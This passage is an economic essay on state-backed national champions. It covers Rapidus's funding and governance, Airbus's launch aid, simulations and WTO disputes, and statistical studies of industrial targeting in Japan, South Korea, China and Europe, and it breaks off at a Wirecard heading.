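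By June 2026 the state had provided Rapidus with ¥2.6 trillion, mostly for research and equipment, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK. The state had also bought ¥250 billion of the company's shares. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts total capital at ¥425 billion, so private shareholders had invested about ¥175 billion, roughly a fifteenth of what the state had provided. In October METI asked for another ¥400 billion to buy shares through fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

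METI has tried to keep politicians out of Rapidus's daily management. Many of the state's shares carry no votes, and private shareholders normally hold more than 80% of the votes. The state can also use a "golden share" to veto important decisions on grounds of economic security. If Rapidus is close to insolvency, or has falsified its accounts or misled the government, and talks fail to fix the problem, the state can convert its other shares to take at least two thirds of the votes. NAMC had no comparably clear arrangement.

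These rules determine who takes charge of a failing Rapidus, but not when the government would stop funding it. METI says it monitors progress strictly and will decide on later support accordingly. Yet its minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed, which makes a threat to stop paying hard to believe. The plan also relies on more than ¥2 trillion of private loans, some guaranteed by the state. A second lender can impose discipline, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, but a guaranteed lender has much less reason to refuse to lend.

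The technical results are mixed. Rapidus made a 2-nanometre prototype in July 2025. But in November 2026, Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* described trouble turning working transistors into working memory cells, which every processor needs. On 3 December the company postponed its high-performance chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making simpler 2-nanometre chips, for uses such as cars and robots, in the second half of fiscal 2027.

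Rapidus says it postponed shipments because customers had asked for more demanding specifications. That is probably one reason, but the Japanese business daily Nikkei also reported difficulties with stable production and slow progress on the memory cells, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC, meanwhile, has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple since the summer.

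Rapidus said in April 2025 that it was talking to several companies, including Apple, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. By early 2026 it was talking to more than sixty potential customers, most of them foreign. James (2026) notes in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that none had committed to a large order by July. A chip plant costs nearly as much to run at half capacity as at full capacity, so orders matter as much to Rapidus as the technology.

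It is too early to call Rapidus a failure, since new chip processes are often late. Unlike the computer makers of the 1960s, it has no domestic rival, so the main check on it is foreign customers, who can buy from TSMC or Samsung and have no reason to favour it. METI plans to create demand for advanced chips inside Japan, and in November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to consider using public purchasing, including defence, to support strategic industries. Such orders would help to fill the plant but would provide little evidence that Rapidus can compete.

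## Airbus: simulations and trade rulings

Japan failed to build a profitable airliner with the state company NAMC, and a private company, Mitsubishi, later failed too. Airbus began much as NAMC had, with public money, a group of parts makers and few customers, but by 2019 it had passed Boeing to become the largest aerospace company by revenue. Two economic simulations have estimated who gained and lost from Airbus. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between governments, spent years deciding whether the public aid to Airbus had broken its rules.

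### From the A300 to the A320

In 1965 the British, French and West German governments set up a working group on a wide-body airliner, a large aircraft with two aisles. Two years later they agreed to pay the whole cost of developing it. Their manufacturers were in trouble, with British and French deliveries down by half since 1960, according to *How Airbus took off* (2025), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress. Airbus Industrie, the consortium that would build and sell the aircraft, was formed in 1970.

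Roger Béteille, the engineer who led the programme, spent a lot of time asking airlines what they wanted. The A300 was supposed to have 300 seats, but Air France and Lufthansa preferred something smaller, so Béteille cut it to 225–250. The smaller aircraft could use an American engine instead of an expensive one from Rolls-Royce. Britain's government left the project, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley still made the wings, and Britain later returned with a smaller share. Béteille also made English the project's official language and banned metric measurements, which made the aircraft easier to sell in the United States.

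The A300 entered service in 1974, soon after the first oil crisis, and sold badly. According to Baldwin and Krugman, Airbus delivered only 57 in the first five years. In 1977 it let Eastern Airlines try four aircraft and three spare engines for one dollar, an offer that an ordinary private company could hardly have afforded. Eastern liked the low fuel consumption and became Airbus's first American customer. Deliveries reached 46 in 1982, then fell to 21 in 1983 after Boeing's 767 arrived.

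The bigger success was the A320, a single-aisle aircraft with 150 to 180 seats that entered service in 1988. Its computers sent the pilot's commands to the wings and tail as electric signals, which removed heavy mechanical parts. Many airlines were about to replace Boeing 727s and DC-9s that were more than twenty years old. The A320 also started slowly, and British and French orders helped it through the early years. It later became the most popular airliner family in history.

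### How launch aid works

Launch aid is a government loan for developing a particular aircraft, which the manufacturer repays through a levy on each one it sells. In a hypothetical case, a new airliner costs €3 billion to develop. Governments lend €1 billion, the one-third maximum set by a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe, and Airbus provides the other €2 billion. Everyone expects 500 sales, so the governments set the levy at €2.5 million per aircraft.

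| Aircraft sold | Levies paid (€ million) | Governments' gain or loss, before interest (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | +250 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 250 | 625 | −375 |
| 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

If only half the expected number of aircraft sell, taxpayers lose €375 million of the original loan and receive no interest. With an ordinary loan, Airbus would still owe the full amount. Baldwin and Krugman describe the early Airbus loans as nominally debt but much like shares in practice, because the consortium had to repay them only if it made profits. Airbus would also lose much of its own €2 billion in the example, so it still has good reason to avoid launching a bad aircraft, though less than if it carried all the risk.

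A loan that Airbus repays in full can still be a poor deal for the lender. If the 500 aircraft sell at 25 a year for twenty years, starting in the sixth year after the loan, the governments collect €1.25 billion, a return of only about 1.5% a year. A bank would demand a much higher return for risking its whole loan on an unproven aircraft.

This is why the two sides in the trade dispute could quote such different numbers. The United States said that $15 billion of launch aid had saved Airbus more than $100 billion in borrowing costs, Flight International reported. Europe replied that Airbus had repaid more than €7 billion since 1992, 40% more than it had received from governments in that time. The American figure depends heavily on the interest rate that a commercial lender would have charged, compounded over decades. The European figure compares repayments that include levies on older aircraft,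 such as the A320, with loans for newer ones, and it doesn't show that any particular loan earned a commercial return.

### Two simulations of a world without Airbus

Baldwin and Krugman estimated what would have happened without aid for the A300, which is necessary for judging whether the aid was worth its cost. In their model, Airbus and Boeing sell identical wide-body aircraft, and each spends $1.5 billion on development. Costs then fall with experience, by about 13% each time a firm's total output doubles. Each firm chooses how many aircraft to build, taking the other's plans as given. Airbus delivers from 1979 and Boeing from 1982, and both stop in 1998.

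They took the development cost and the learning rate from industry estimates. They had to guess how strongly buyers respond to price, and they set Boeing's required return arbitrarily at 5%. They then adjusted the two firms' costs until the model matched the 1984 price of $50 million and Airbus's market share of about 40%. The match implied that Airbus's production costs would have been 17% above Boeing's even if both had built the same number of aircraft.

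In a second run of the model, without Airbus, Boeing had a monopoly and charged $69 million in 1984. The table compares the two runs in billions of 1974 dollars, with future gains and losses discounted by 5% a year. The gain to buyers is the benefit from cheaper and earlier aircraft.

| Effect of Airbus | Europe | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to buyers | +1.43 | +2.30 | +1.81 |
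| Cost of the subsidy | −1.47 | – | – |
| Boeing's lost profit | – | −5.28 | – |
| Total | −0.04 | −2.98 | +1.81 |

Europe roughly broke even, because cheaper aircraft were worth almost as much to European buyers as the subsidy cost taxpayers. The United States lost nearly $3 billion. The world's net loss across the three regions was about $1.2 billion.

The result for Europe depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Europe comes out more than $0.5 billion ahead if future gains are discounted by 3% a year, but loses nearly $0.9 billion at 10%. The assumption about demand matters even more. If buyers are less sensitive to price, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion, while European buyers gain almost $2 billion. The United States, by contrast, lost under every demand assumption that Baldwin and Krugman tested in this version of the model.

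Two economists published criticisms alongside the paper. Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the subsidy from the model instead of measuring it. He also thought it peculiar to treat Boeing as unsubsidised, given its military work. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas, the other American manufacturer, might have built a competing aircraft if Airbus had not. In that case, Boeing would not have had a monopoly, and Airbus would deserve less credit for the lower price.

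A second simulation, by Damien Neven and Paul Seabright, deals with Mann's point by including three firms, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus, so that Boeing still has a competitor when Airbus is removed. Britain's trade department commissioned the study, which appeared in 1995, ten years before Seabright's essay on champions. Neven and Seabright found that Airbus had lowered aircraft prices by only about 3.5%. They expected it to earn a return of 6% to 11% on its investment and to reduce Boeing's profits by at least $100 billion. Overall, they found that Airbus made Europe better off but the world as a whole worse off.

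Boeing loses a great deal in both simulations, but for different reasons. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, Boeing sells more aircraft when it competes with Airbus (573) than it does without a competitor (542), so its loss comes from lower prices. In Neven and Seabright's model, most of the loss must come from orders that went to Airbus, because a 3.5% price cut would cost Boeing $100 billion only if it had sales of nearly $3 trillion.

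Europe's gain probably has a different source too. It comes from cheaper aircraft in Baldwin and Krugman's model, but here prices change so little that it must come largely from Airbus's own profits, which is close to rent shifting. In both models, the world probably loses because two firms each pay to develop a similar aircraft and to learn how to build it cheaply.

Both studies rely on costs that manufacturers keep secret, and Neven and Seabright also had to forecast decades of sales. Their sponsor, the trade department, was not neutral because it had provided launch aid itself.

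The more serious weakness is that both studies assume Airbus would not have existed without the aid, and therefore credit it with everything Airbus did. Baldwin and Krugman partly built this into their method by setting aside demand assumptions that would have given the A300 a return much above 3.5%, because private investors might then have funded it. Neven and Seabright's figures make the assumption harder to defend. If investors could have expected 11%, some might have paid for Airbus themselves, and the public money would have achieved little. But nobody in 1970 could have been confident of such a return, and the A300's first five years would have scared off most private investors.

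### What the trade rulings decided

In 2004 the United States brought a WTO case against European aid to Airbus, and the European Union brought one against American aid to Boeing. The American case credited European industrial policy with success more firmly than most economists would have. USTR's *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States of America* (2006) argued that four European governments had set out to create the world's largest maker of airliners and that "they have succeeded."

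The complaint listed more than 300 instances of aid over almost forty years, according to *The WTO EC*, an overview from the American Society of International Law. WTO rules don't forbid most subsidies outright. The complaining country has to show that a subsidy exists and that it has caused serious harm, for instance by taking away sales. A government loan counts as a subsidy if the borrower pays less than a commercial lender would have charged.

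In 2010 a WTO panel found that Airbus had received about $15 billion of launch aid, covering every model it had made. By USTR's account, the panel concluded that this cheap financing had allowed Airbus to introduce new models despite their enormous cost and risk. The Appellate Body upheld the central finding in May 2011. According to its summary on beSpacific, a legal research site, launch aid for aircraft from the A300 to the A380 had caused "serious prejudice" to American interests.

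However, the Appellate Body reversed the panel's ruling that German, Spanish and British aid for the A380 was the kind of export subsidy that WTO rules ban regardless of its effects. European governments could therefore keep using launch aid, as long as they charged commercial rates or did no serious harm to a competitor.

The two sides then argued about whether Europe had complied. According to 50skyshades, an aviation news site, a second panel agreed with the United States that Airbus could not have brought out the A350, its next long-range aircraft, without the launch aid for earlier models. This partly supports the assumption behind the simulations, though it concerns a much later aircraft than the A300. In a 2018 statement published by EUbusiness, the EU said that the Appellate Body had rejected 94% of the American claims. But the remaining 6% covered the A350 and the A380, two of Airbus's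 most expensive projects, and were enough for the United States to impose duties on $7.5 billion of European exports.

The WTO also ruled against the United States, finding that Boeing had benefited at Airbus's expense from research support by NASA and the Defense Department, tax breaks in Washington State and the city of Wichita, and federal tax relief for exporters. Harris was therefore right to object to Baldwin and Krugman treating Boeing as unsubsidised. Part of the 17% cost gap in their model may reflect American aid. By 2019 only the Washington State tax break still violated the rules, according to an American statement quoted by Third World Network. That tax break was worth about $100 million a year.

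The rulings are strong evidence that Airbus received aid on below-market terms and that the aid changed who sold aircraft to whom, because each side had good reason to attack the other's case. They don't show whether Europe gained, because the WTO doesn't assess that. A subsidy can break the rules by taking enough orders from Boeing, even if it makes flying cheaper worldwide, and a subsidy wasted on an aircraft nobody buys may be legal.

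In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years. They also agreed that any financing for large civil aircraft should be on market terms (USTR, 2021). They did not settle what to do about past aid to Airbus, and left existing support to a working group, Air Freight News reported.

### The A380

The A380 is a double-deck airliner that can hold more than 800 people. Airbus expected airlines to fly passengers between a few large airports in very big aircraft, then transfer them to smaller planes. But by the time the A380 entered service in 2007, passengers were willing to pay more to fly direct. Airbus delivered 251 A380s before stopping production in 2021, and never came close to recovering the development cost, which Works in Progress puts at $25 billion.

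Concorde's planners had made a similar mistake by betting on a single forecast of how people would want to travel. But Airbus sold enough A320s to absorb the loss on the A380, and it made the decision to end production itself. The governments that had provided launch aid shared the loss, since Airbus pays no more levies on an aircraft it no longer makes.

The A380 also weakens the case for continuing the aid. The A320 had made Airbus profitable by the mid-1990s, so when Airbus launched the A380 at the end of 2000, it was no longer a newcomer that needed time to learn. Governments still lent it money for the A380, and later for the A350. This fits the prediction that aid outlasts its purpose, although the WTO panel's finding on the A350 suggests that Airbus would have offered fewer models without the aid.

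Airbus's overall success rests heavily on the A320. Baldwin and Krugman's central estimate is that Europe roughly broke even on the A300, and the A380 lost a great deal of money. A government that had financed only one of these three programmes might easily have picked the wrong one. Financing the A300 also gave the sponsors the chance to try again with the A320, a benefit that Baldwin and Krugman's study could not capture because it covered only the A300.

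### The 2026 loan

On 29 June 2026 the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion ($3.4 billion) of loans to Airbus for research on civil and military aircraft, its largest corporate financing ever. It signed a first instalment of €1 billion. AviationPros' *EU Development Bank Invests Record Sum of €3 Billion in Airbus* quotes the bank's president, Nadia Calviño, as saying that Europe could move fast "to support its champions".

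Boeing asked the US government in July to demand a full account of the terms. It complained that the announcement came four days after the EU had decided to extend the 2021 truce, according to Hepher and Shepardson's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. It also noted that the loans run until 2030, when Airbus plans to begin developing a successor to the A320neo, the current version of the A320.

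The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took up the complaint on 26 October. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, he said that his office still had no details and that the loan might violate the truce. The EU replied the next day that the financing was fully in line with the 2021 deal. Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), an AFP report, quotes a spokesperson saying that the loan was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" and adds that the spokesperson promised to provide the necessary information.

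The EU seems to be right that this is not launch aid in the old sense. The European Investment Bank (EIB) calls it a normal loan with interest, and nobody has produced evidence that repayment depends on sales. But research funding is hard to separate from launch aid. The EIB's *TECHEU AIRBUS INNOVATION AND DEFENCE RDI* (2026), the project's official page, gives the aim as supporting "the development of next-generation aircraft". Borrowing for research on wings and engines also leaves Airbus with more of its own money to spend on the next airliner.

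It is harder to say whether the terms are commercial. Airbus's finance chief, Thomas Toepfer, told reporters that the company had borrowed "completely at market level". In the joint press release, however, he praised the loan's "highly competitive terms", according to AirInsight's *R&D Airbus Benefits From European Loans*. The bank's project page also mentions "moderate cost advantages". These statements are compatible if the discount is small. If the bank charged half a percentage point less than a commercial lender, Airbus would save €15 million a year on the full €3 billion, less than 0.5% of the €3.15 billion it spent on research and development in 2025. But outsiders can't check this without knowing the interest rate. The WTO classed earlier EIB loans to Airbus as subsidies, though it dismissed the American claims about their role.

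Boeing's complaint about timing is weaker. The bank's project page gives a signature date of 29 April and a publication date of 5 May. Anyone following the bank's lending could therefore have learned of the loan, though not its terms, well before the EU extended the truce.

Airbus does not appear to need this money to survive. The loan would cover about two fifths of a €7.2 billion research programme, and a company of its size could probably borrow the same amount from banks or bond investors. But European governments would find it hard to abandon the loan now that an American official has attacked it. "There's no way Europe backs away from this one," Marc Busch, a professor at Georgetown University, told Rogelberg, citing Airbus's 135,000 jobs in Europe.

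That loyalty might harm other industries. The truce suspended tariffs that the two sides had imposed on about $11.5 billion worth of goods, many of them unrelated to aircraft. Neither simulation included such retaliation among the costs of backing Airbus.

### Why Airbus succeeded

Works in Progress gives most of the credit to Airbus's attention to its customers. Concorde is the best comparison, because the French and British governments funded it in the same years, in the same industry and with at least as much patience. Concorde's engineers started from a target speed, while Béteille at Airbus started from what airlines wanted to buy. But despite this attention to customers, the A300 won few orders in its first five years, and Airbus later misjudged demand for the A380.

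Airbus delivered 57 aircraft in those five years and survived because its owners could wait for a return. A private company in that position would probably have left civil aviation, as the American company Lockheed did after heavy losses. Lockheed's wide-body, the L-1011, had competed with McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 in a market too small for both. Long-term funding was not enough by itself, though, since Concorde and Bull also had plenty of it.

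Patient state backing was more useful in aircraft than in computing. A successful airliner sells for about twenty years, and the next model does much the same job a little more cheaply, so Airbus could arrive late and still find buyers. Bull had hardly caught up with one generation of computers before customers wanted the next. Seabright's exception for aerospace rests on a similar argument. Yet Japan's two airliners failed in the same industry, so these conditions help only a firm that can make an aircraft airlines want and get it certified on time.

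Luck also helped. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas weakened each other just as Airbus entered the market. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, they began to route passengers through hubs and needed smaller aircraft to feed them, which suited the A320. The oil crisis first reduced Airbus's orders but later made its fuel-saving twin-engine design more attractive. Boeing's mistakes explain Airbus's present lead better than its rise. Critics date Boeing's decline from its purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997, by which time the A320 had been in service for nine years and Airbus was profitable. The two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX came in 2018 and 2019.

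The comparisons suggest that Airbus needed both a product that airlines wanted and owners who would wait for them to buy it, in an industry slow enough for waiting to work. There are too few cases to say how much each contributed. The explanation would also have been of little use to a minister at the time. Airbus delivered 15 aircraft in 1978, one fewer than the year before, and a sceptical official could reasonably have concluded that Europe was paying for another Concorde.

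## Statistical studies of targeted industries

Famous cases such as Concorde and Airbus are a poor guide to what government support usually does, because few people have written about the ordinary factories that received cheap loans in the same years. Statistical studies try to correct for this by covering all of a country's industries, or thousands of firms.

These studies have their own selection problem. Governments don't choose industries at random, so the results depend on what the supported industries are compared with. Support for an industry that is already growing will seem to have caused the growth, and support for a declining one will seem to have failed even if the industry would have shrunk faster without it. In an early version of a study of British investment subsidies, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues found that simple comparisons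 understated the subsidies' effect because the money went to plants and areas that were doing badly.

### Where Japan's support went

In the 1980s many Western scholars believed that Japan's government had moved resources out of stagnating industries and into promising ones. Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, tested this on 13 broad sectors. They measured four kinds of help: cheap loans from the Japan Development Bank, tax relief, subsidies and protection from imports. For each kind, they calculated how much more or less help a sector received than the average sector that year, since help given equally to every sector creates no reason to move workers or capital between them. They then checked whether favoured sectors had faster productivity growth one and five years later.

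A disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where expansion makes each unit more expensive to produce. The infant-industry and rent-shifting arguments both imply the opposite allocation. The support drew workers and capital into the favoured sectors, but Beason and Weinstein found no evidence that it raised productivity. If anything, productivity grew more slowly in sectors that received more support.

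The finding about where the support went is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan's government mainly backed winners, and it doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened without the policy. The productivity result is weaker. Beason and Weinstein themselves thought governments help declining sectors partly to avoid the disruption of a collapse. If so, supported sectors would show slow productivity growth even where the support had done some good.

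### Was it politics?

While an undergraduate at Columbia University, Pinkovskiy (2008) repeated the analysis for the 1990s in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*. He covered 20 sectors, including farming and services, and looked at loans, taxes and subsidies. Together these explained only about 2% of the variation in productivity growth, and none had a statistically significant effect.

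That result depends partly on mining, which had by far the largest tax breaks and falling productivity. When Pinkovskiy left mining out, tax relief appeared to raise productivity. He suspected a flaw in the data, because the tax office reported a single figure for all machinery makers, though some were thriving while others shrank. When he dropped the machinery sectors as well, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate fell by only about 40%, and a real effect is harder to detect with less data.

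Pinkovskiy concluded that political influence explained the pattern of support better than economic growth did. Farming, mining and textiles had received favours for most of the postwar period and had powerful advocates in government. His conclusion is plausible, but he did not measure votes, donations or lobbying, and some of the largest favours have other explanations. The Development Bank lent heavily to electricity, gas and water companies, which many governments help to finance, and he thought the "subsidies" to banks were probably rescues after the financial crisis.

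To isolate the effect of political connections, Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026) compared Brazilian firms tied to the winners and losers of very close mayoral elections. These ties included having supplied a candidate's campaign or having an owner who belonged to an allied party. Because luck largely decides such close races, the two groups of firms should otherwise be alike. Firms tied to winners got more and larger public contracts, but did not employ more people or pay them more. The study shows that connections alone can affect who receives public money, but the effect could be much smaller for a national champion in Europe or Japan, because the study covers local contracts in a country with weak checks on officials.

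### Finer data on Japan

Kozo Kiyota and Tetsuji Okazaki raised two objections to Beason and Weinstein's method. First, MITI chose its targets at a much more detailed level than 13 sectors, and in a category as broad as electrical machinery, a failure elsewhere can mask a success in computers. Second, the period covers two very different systems, because MITI lost its power to ration foreign currency, and therefore imports, in the early 1960s. A third problem is that support for one sector can benefit another. If state loans made steel cheaper, carmakers gained, and comparing steel with cars would understate the loans' benefits.

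To get round the first two problems, Kiyota and Okazaki (2016), in *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s*, studied 227 manufacturing industries from 1960 to 1969, as Japan lifted its import limits. They used MITI's official bulletins to find when the limits on each industry's main product ended. They compared each industry with its own earlier trend, after allowing for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

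Lifting the limits seemed to raise productivity, as many historians of Japan believed it had, until Kiyota and Okazaki allowed for the rapid growth of the whole economy. They still found that output and employment fell, though by less in industries with high tariffs. Neither the tariffs nor the end of the limits had a clear effect on output per worker. So protection made industries larger, but there is no sign that it made them more or less efficient.

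The productivity result is not very secure. An earlier version of the research, which Kiyota and Okazaki summarised in *Industrial policy and productivity*, used 100 industries and found a small, delayed gain after the limits ended. In the larger sample, the limits ended for 163 of the 227 industries in 1961 and 1962, which left few protected industries to compare them with. The study also begins too late to show whether protection had helped industries learn in the 1950s.

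Data on individual firms show more clearly how companies responded. *Does government promote or hinder capital accumulation?* (Hatase and Matsubayashi, 2016) follows firms in steel, textiles, chemicals and paper from 1964 and uses historical records to date each government action. Measures to encourage investment generally worked in steel, chemicals and textiles, but measures to restrain it had little effect and sometimes backfired, particularly when officials based the limits on each firm's current capacity or share of production. A firm that expected such a limit had a reason to build early and claim a larger share. This supports Shimamoto's explanation of the petrochemical industry, where MITI's minimum plant size led companies to build far too much.

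More investment did not necessarily make firms more efficient. In two earlier studies, one of large firms and one of cotton spinners, Kiyota and Okazaki found that Japanese policy generally raised output per worker but not total factor productivity. Workers had more machines, but firms did not produce more from a given amount of labour and machinery.

### Research consortia

The Japanese government sponsored many research consortia, of which the VLSI chip project was the most famous. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), collected nearly all of those formed between 1980 and 1992 and had enough data to analyse about 145. They counted the members' patents in each consortium's technologies before, during and after the project. They compared the members with similar firms that had not joined, because only firms with strong laboratories took part.

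The first estimates suggested large gains from joining a consortium. In the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, membership raised patenting by only about 5%. Non-members also took out more patents in the same fields after a consortium began. Either the results spread to them, or officials had chosen fields where patenting was about to rise anyway.

The members' lead over other firms shrank towards the end of a typical project and grew again afterwards. Until 1990, the consortium usually owned patents from the joint research, so Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that firms were holding back discoveries until they could own them. Governments that subsidise young industries also lack information that the firms have.

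Consortia worked best when they did basic research and when their members already worked on similar technologies. They appeared to do worse when members sold competing products, but the evidence for this was weaker. All these results are based on patents, which may never lead to products. MITI's Fifth Generation project did the basic research it set out to do but produced nothing that customers wanted.

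### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

The strongest evidence for targeting comes from South Korea. In 1973 its government began to promote steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mainly through loans at interest rates about five percentage points below normal. The drive ended after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986.

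The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If a targeted industry triples its output while other industries grow by half, its output has doubled relative to theirs, and the researcher attributes the doubling to the policy. This is valid only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the policy. In Korea, they had grown at similar rates before 1973.

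The government's motives also make the comparison more believable. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would stop giving direct military support to its Asian allies, and South Korea wanted the materials to make its own weapons. Foreign lenders doubted that South Korea could succeed, and the World Bank concluded that it had no comparative advantage in steel. So officials were probably not just choosing industries that everyone expected to grow. But they borrowed parts of the programme from a Japanese plan and could see which heavy industries had done well in a similar economy. Lane partly dealt with this by comparing Korean industries with the same industries in other countries.

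Output in the targeted industries more than doubled relative to other manufacturing, and output per worker was more than 15% higher. The lead lasted after the drive ended, and export gains took years to appear, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the benefit. Lane also found that industries that bought a lot from the targeted ones expanded and later exported more. Their prices fell too, although the decline began before 1973. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little.

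The industries Lane studied seem to have passed Mill's test, since they remained competitive after the main support ended. But Lane did not measure the programme's cost, so the figures cannot show whether they passed Bastable's test, which requires the benefits to repay the cost. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, used records of subsidies to individual Korean firms and found that the recipients were still larger than other firms thirty years later, though larger firms are not necessarily more efficient.

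### China and the value of competition

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) examines whether the way a government distributes support changes its effect. The argument starts with two strong firms that would each rather have a market to itself. A subsidy for one market, open to both firms, can bring them into competition, and each then has to innovate to get ahead. If only one firm can receive the subsidy, the other stays in its own market. The argument also assumes that the firms can't easily agree to keep prices high.

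They tested this on all of China's medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, using the fact that the industries receiving support differed from city to city. Productivity grew faster where governments spread support across many firms in a sector or favoured younger and more productive firms. *Competition-Friendly Industrial Policy* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Legros, 2025), a later summary, added that only subsidies and tax holidays were associated with higher productivity, while cheap loans and tariffs were not. Support for smaller firms also worked better than support for larger ones.

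The evidence for spreading support widely is better than the evidence for choosing competitive sectors. The 2015 paper recommends both, but the 2025 summary says that subsidies to sectors that were already competitive did not raise productivity. Cities that spread their subsidies widely may also have been better governed in other ways. Aghion and colleagues had no direct data on state-directed loans, so they estimated each firm's interest rate from its accounts. State-owned firms paid about half the rate that private Chinese firms did. If much of the cheap credit went to state firms for political reasons, that might explain why it did so little for productivity.

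The 2025 article also cites the American government's support for Covid-19 vaccines. The government funded six competing projects using three technologies, and all six produced a vaccine that regulators approved. This is a good example of dividing public money between rivals, but it is another famous success, so it is little evidence of how often the approach works.

### What subsidies do for large firms

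Few champions resemble the average firm in these studies, so evidence on large companies is especially useful. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the British study, used changes in European rules about which areas could receive investment subsidies, which did not depend on how any one plant was doing. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%, but only at small firms. Large firms accepted the money without expanding. In the earlier version, "large" could mean as few as 150 employees, and each job cost the government only about $6,300. The scheme was therefore good value for creating jobs in poor areas, though it did not raise total factor productivity.

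Brandão-Marques and Toprak (2024), in *A Bitter Aftertaste*, examined state aid to companies listed in six European countries between 2016 and 2023. To separate the effect of the aid from the reasons for granting it, they used a method that relies on changes over very short periods. They found that aid increased a company's revenue but not its investment or output per worker, and that harm to competitors offset much of the benefit to recipients. The study period included the pandemic and the energy crisis, when governments gave a lot of aid just to keep firms alive, so aid might do more for investment in normal times.

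OECD economists found a similar result for large manufacturers around the world in *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025). Subsidies increased a firm's share of the global market but had no effect, or a negative one, on its investment and productivity. The economists suggested that the firms may have cut their prices or discouraged competitors from investing. This is close to what rent shifting predicts, and it might satisfy a government that only wanted to take sales from foreign companies. Outsiders would find the result hard to check because the OECD's data on subsidies are confidential.

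Subsidies do not always protect established firms from new ones. The OECD study found that sales had not become more concentrated overall. Belloc and Lofaro's *Subsidies, new firms, and productivity in global manufacturing* combined data on more than 30,000 subsidy programmes and 1.2 million manufacturers from 2012 to 2019, and found that more firms started up in sectors exposed to subsidies. The prediction that a champion's domestic rivals will stay out of the market may therefore apply only when the money is reserved for the champion.

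In June 2026 the European Central Bank warned that state aid had risen sharply and that richer governments could afford more of it (Treeck, 2026, *European Central Bank warns of trade-offs as EU embraces industrial policy*). Brandão-Marques and Toprak recommend that the EU pool state aid funds and make firms from all its countries compete for them.

### How this fits the case histories

| Where and when | Study | Effect on size | Effect on productivity |
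|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–90 | Beason and Weinstein | Drew in workers and capital | No gain found |
| Japan, 1960–69 | Kiyota and Okazaki | Output and jobs fell when import limits ended | No clear effect |
| South Korea, 1967–86 | Lane | Output more than doubled relative to other industries | Output per worker over 15% higher |
| China, 1998–2007 | Aghion and colleagues | – | Faster growth where support was spread out |
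| Britain | Criscuolo and colleagues | More jobs, at small firms only | No gain found |
| Six European countries, 2016–23 | Brandão-Marques and Toprak | Higher revenue | No gain found |
| Large manufacturers worldwide | *The market implications of industrial subsidies* | Larger market share | None, or a loss |

State support increases the size of firms much more reliably than it improves them. Public money kept Groupe Bull in business for years, for example, without making its computers more attractive to new customers. The Chinese results fit the contrast in Japan between the computer makers, which shared government help and competed for sales, and NAMC, the country's only airliner maker.

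South Korea fits less well, because much of its cheap credit went to a few large conglomerates. Exports may explain the difference. Aghion and colleagues point out that the successful East Asian policies pushed firms to sell abroad, where they had to compete even if they had few rivals at home. The evidence on research consortia also conflicts with one of the case histories. Branstetter and Sakakibara found some evidence that direct competitors make poor research partners, but Shimamoto thought that Japan's computer makers competed harder after MITI had made them work together. Both could be true, because a firm that learns its rival's methods may compete harder without patenting more.

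Beason and Weinstein's results suggest that the famous Japanese projects were unusual. Computers and chips attracted foreign attention, but mining and textiles were more typical of the sectors Japan's government favoured. A history of MITI's most ambitious projects will therefore make its industrial policy look more forward-looking than it was.

The averages have the opposite weakness. They are of little use in judging a policy that depends on one rare success, and most of these studies leave out lower prices for customers and security of supply. Airbus would barely affect the average in a study of thousands of firms, and Japan's entire aircraft industry would be a small part of a sector dominated by cars and ships. The results are therefore stronger evidence against routine subsidies to large firms than against any particular champion.

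## Official inquiries into firms that supervisors went easy on

The best evidence on lenient supervision comes from inquiries whose members could read internal files and question the people involved, because statistical studies can measure a subsidy's effect on a firm's sales but not how leniently a regulator treats the firm. Such inquiries examined the German payments company Wirecard, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the French state bank Crédit Lyonnais and the Japanese conglomerate Toshiba.

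### Wirecard

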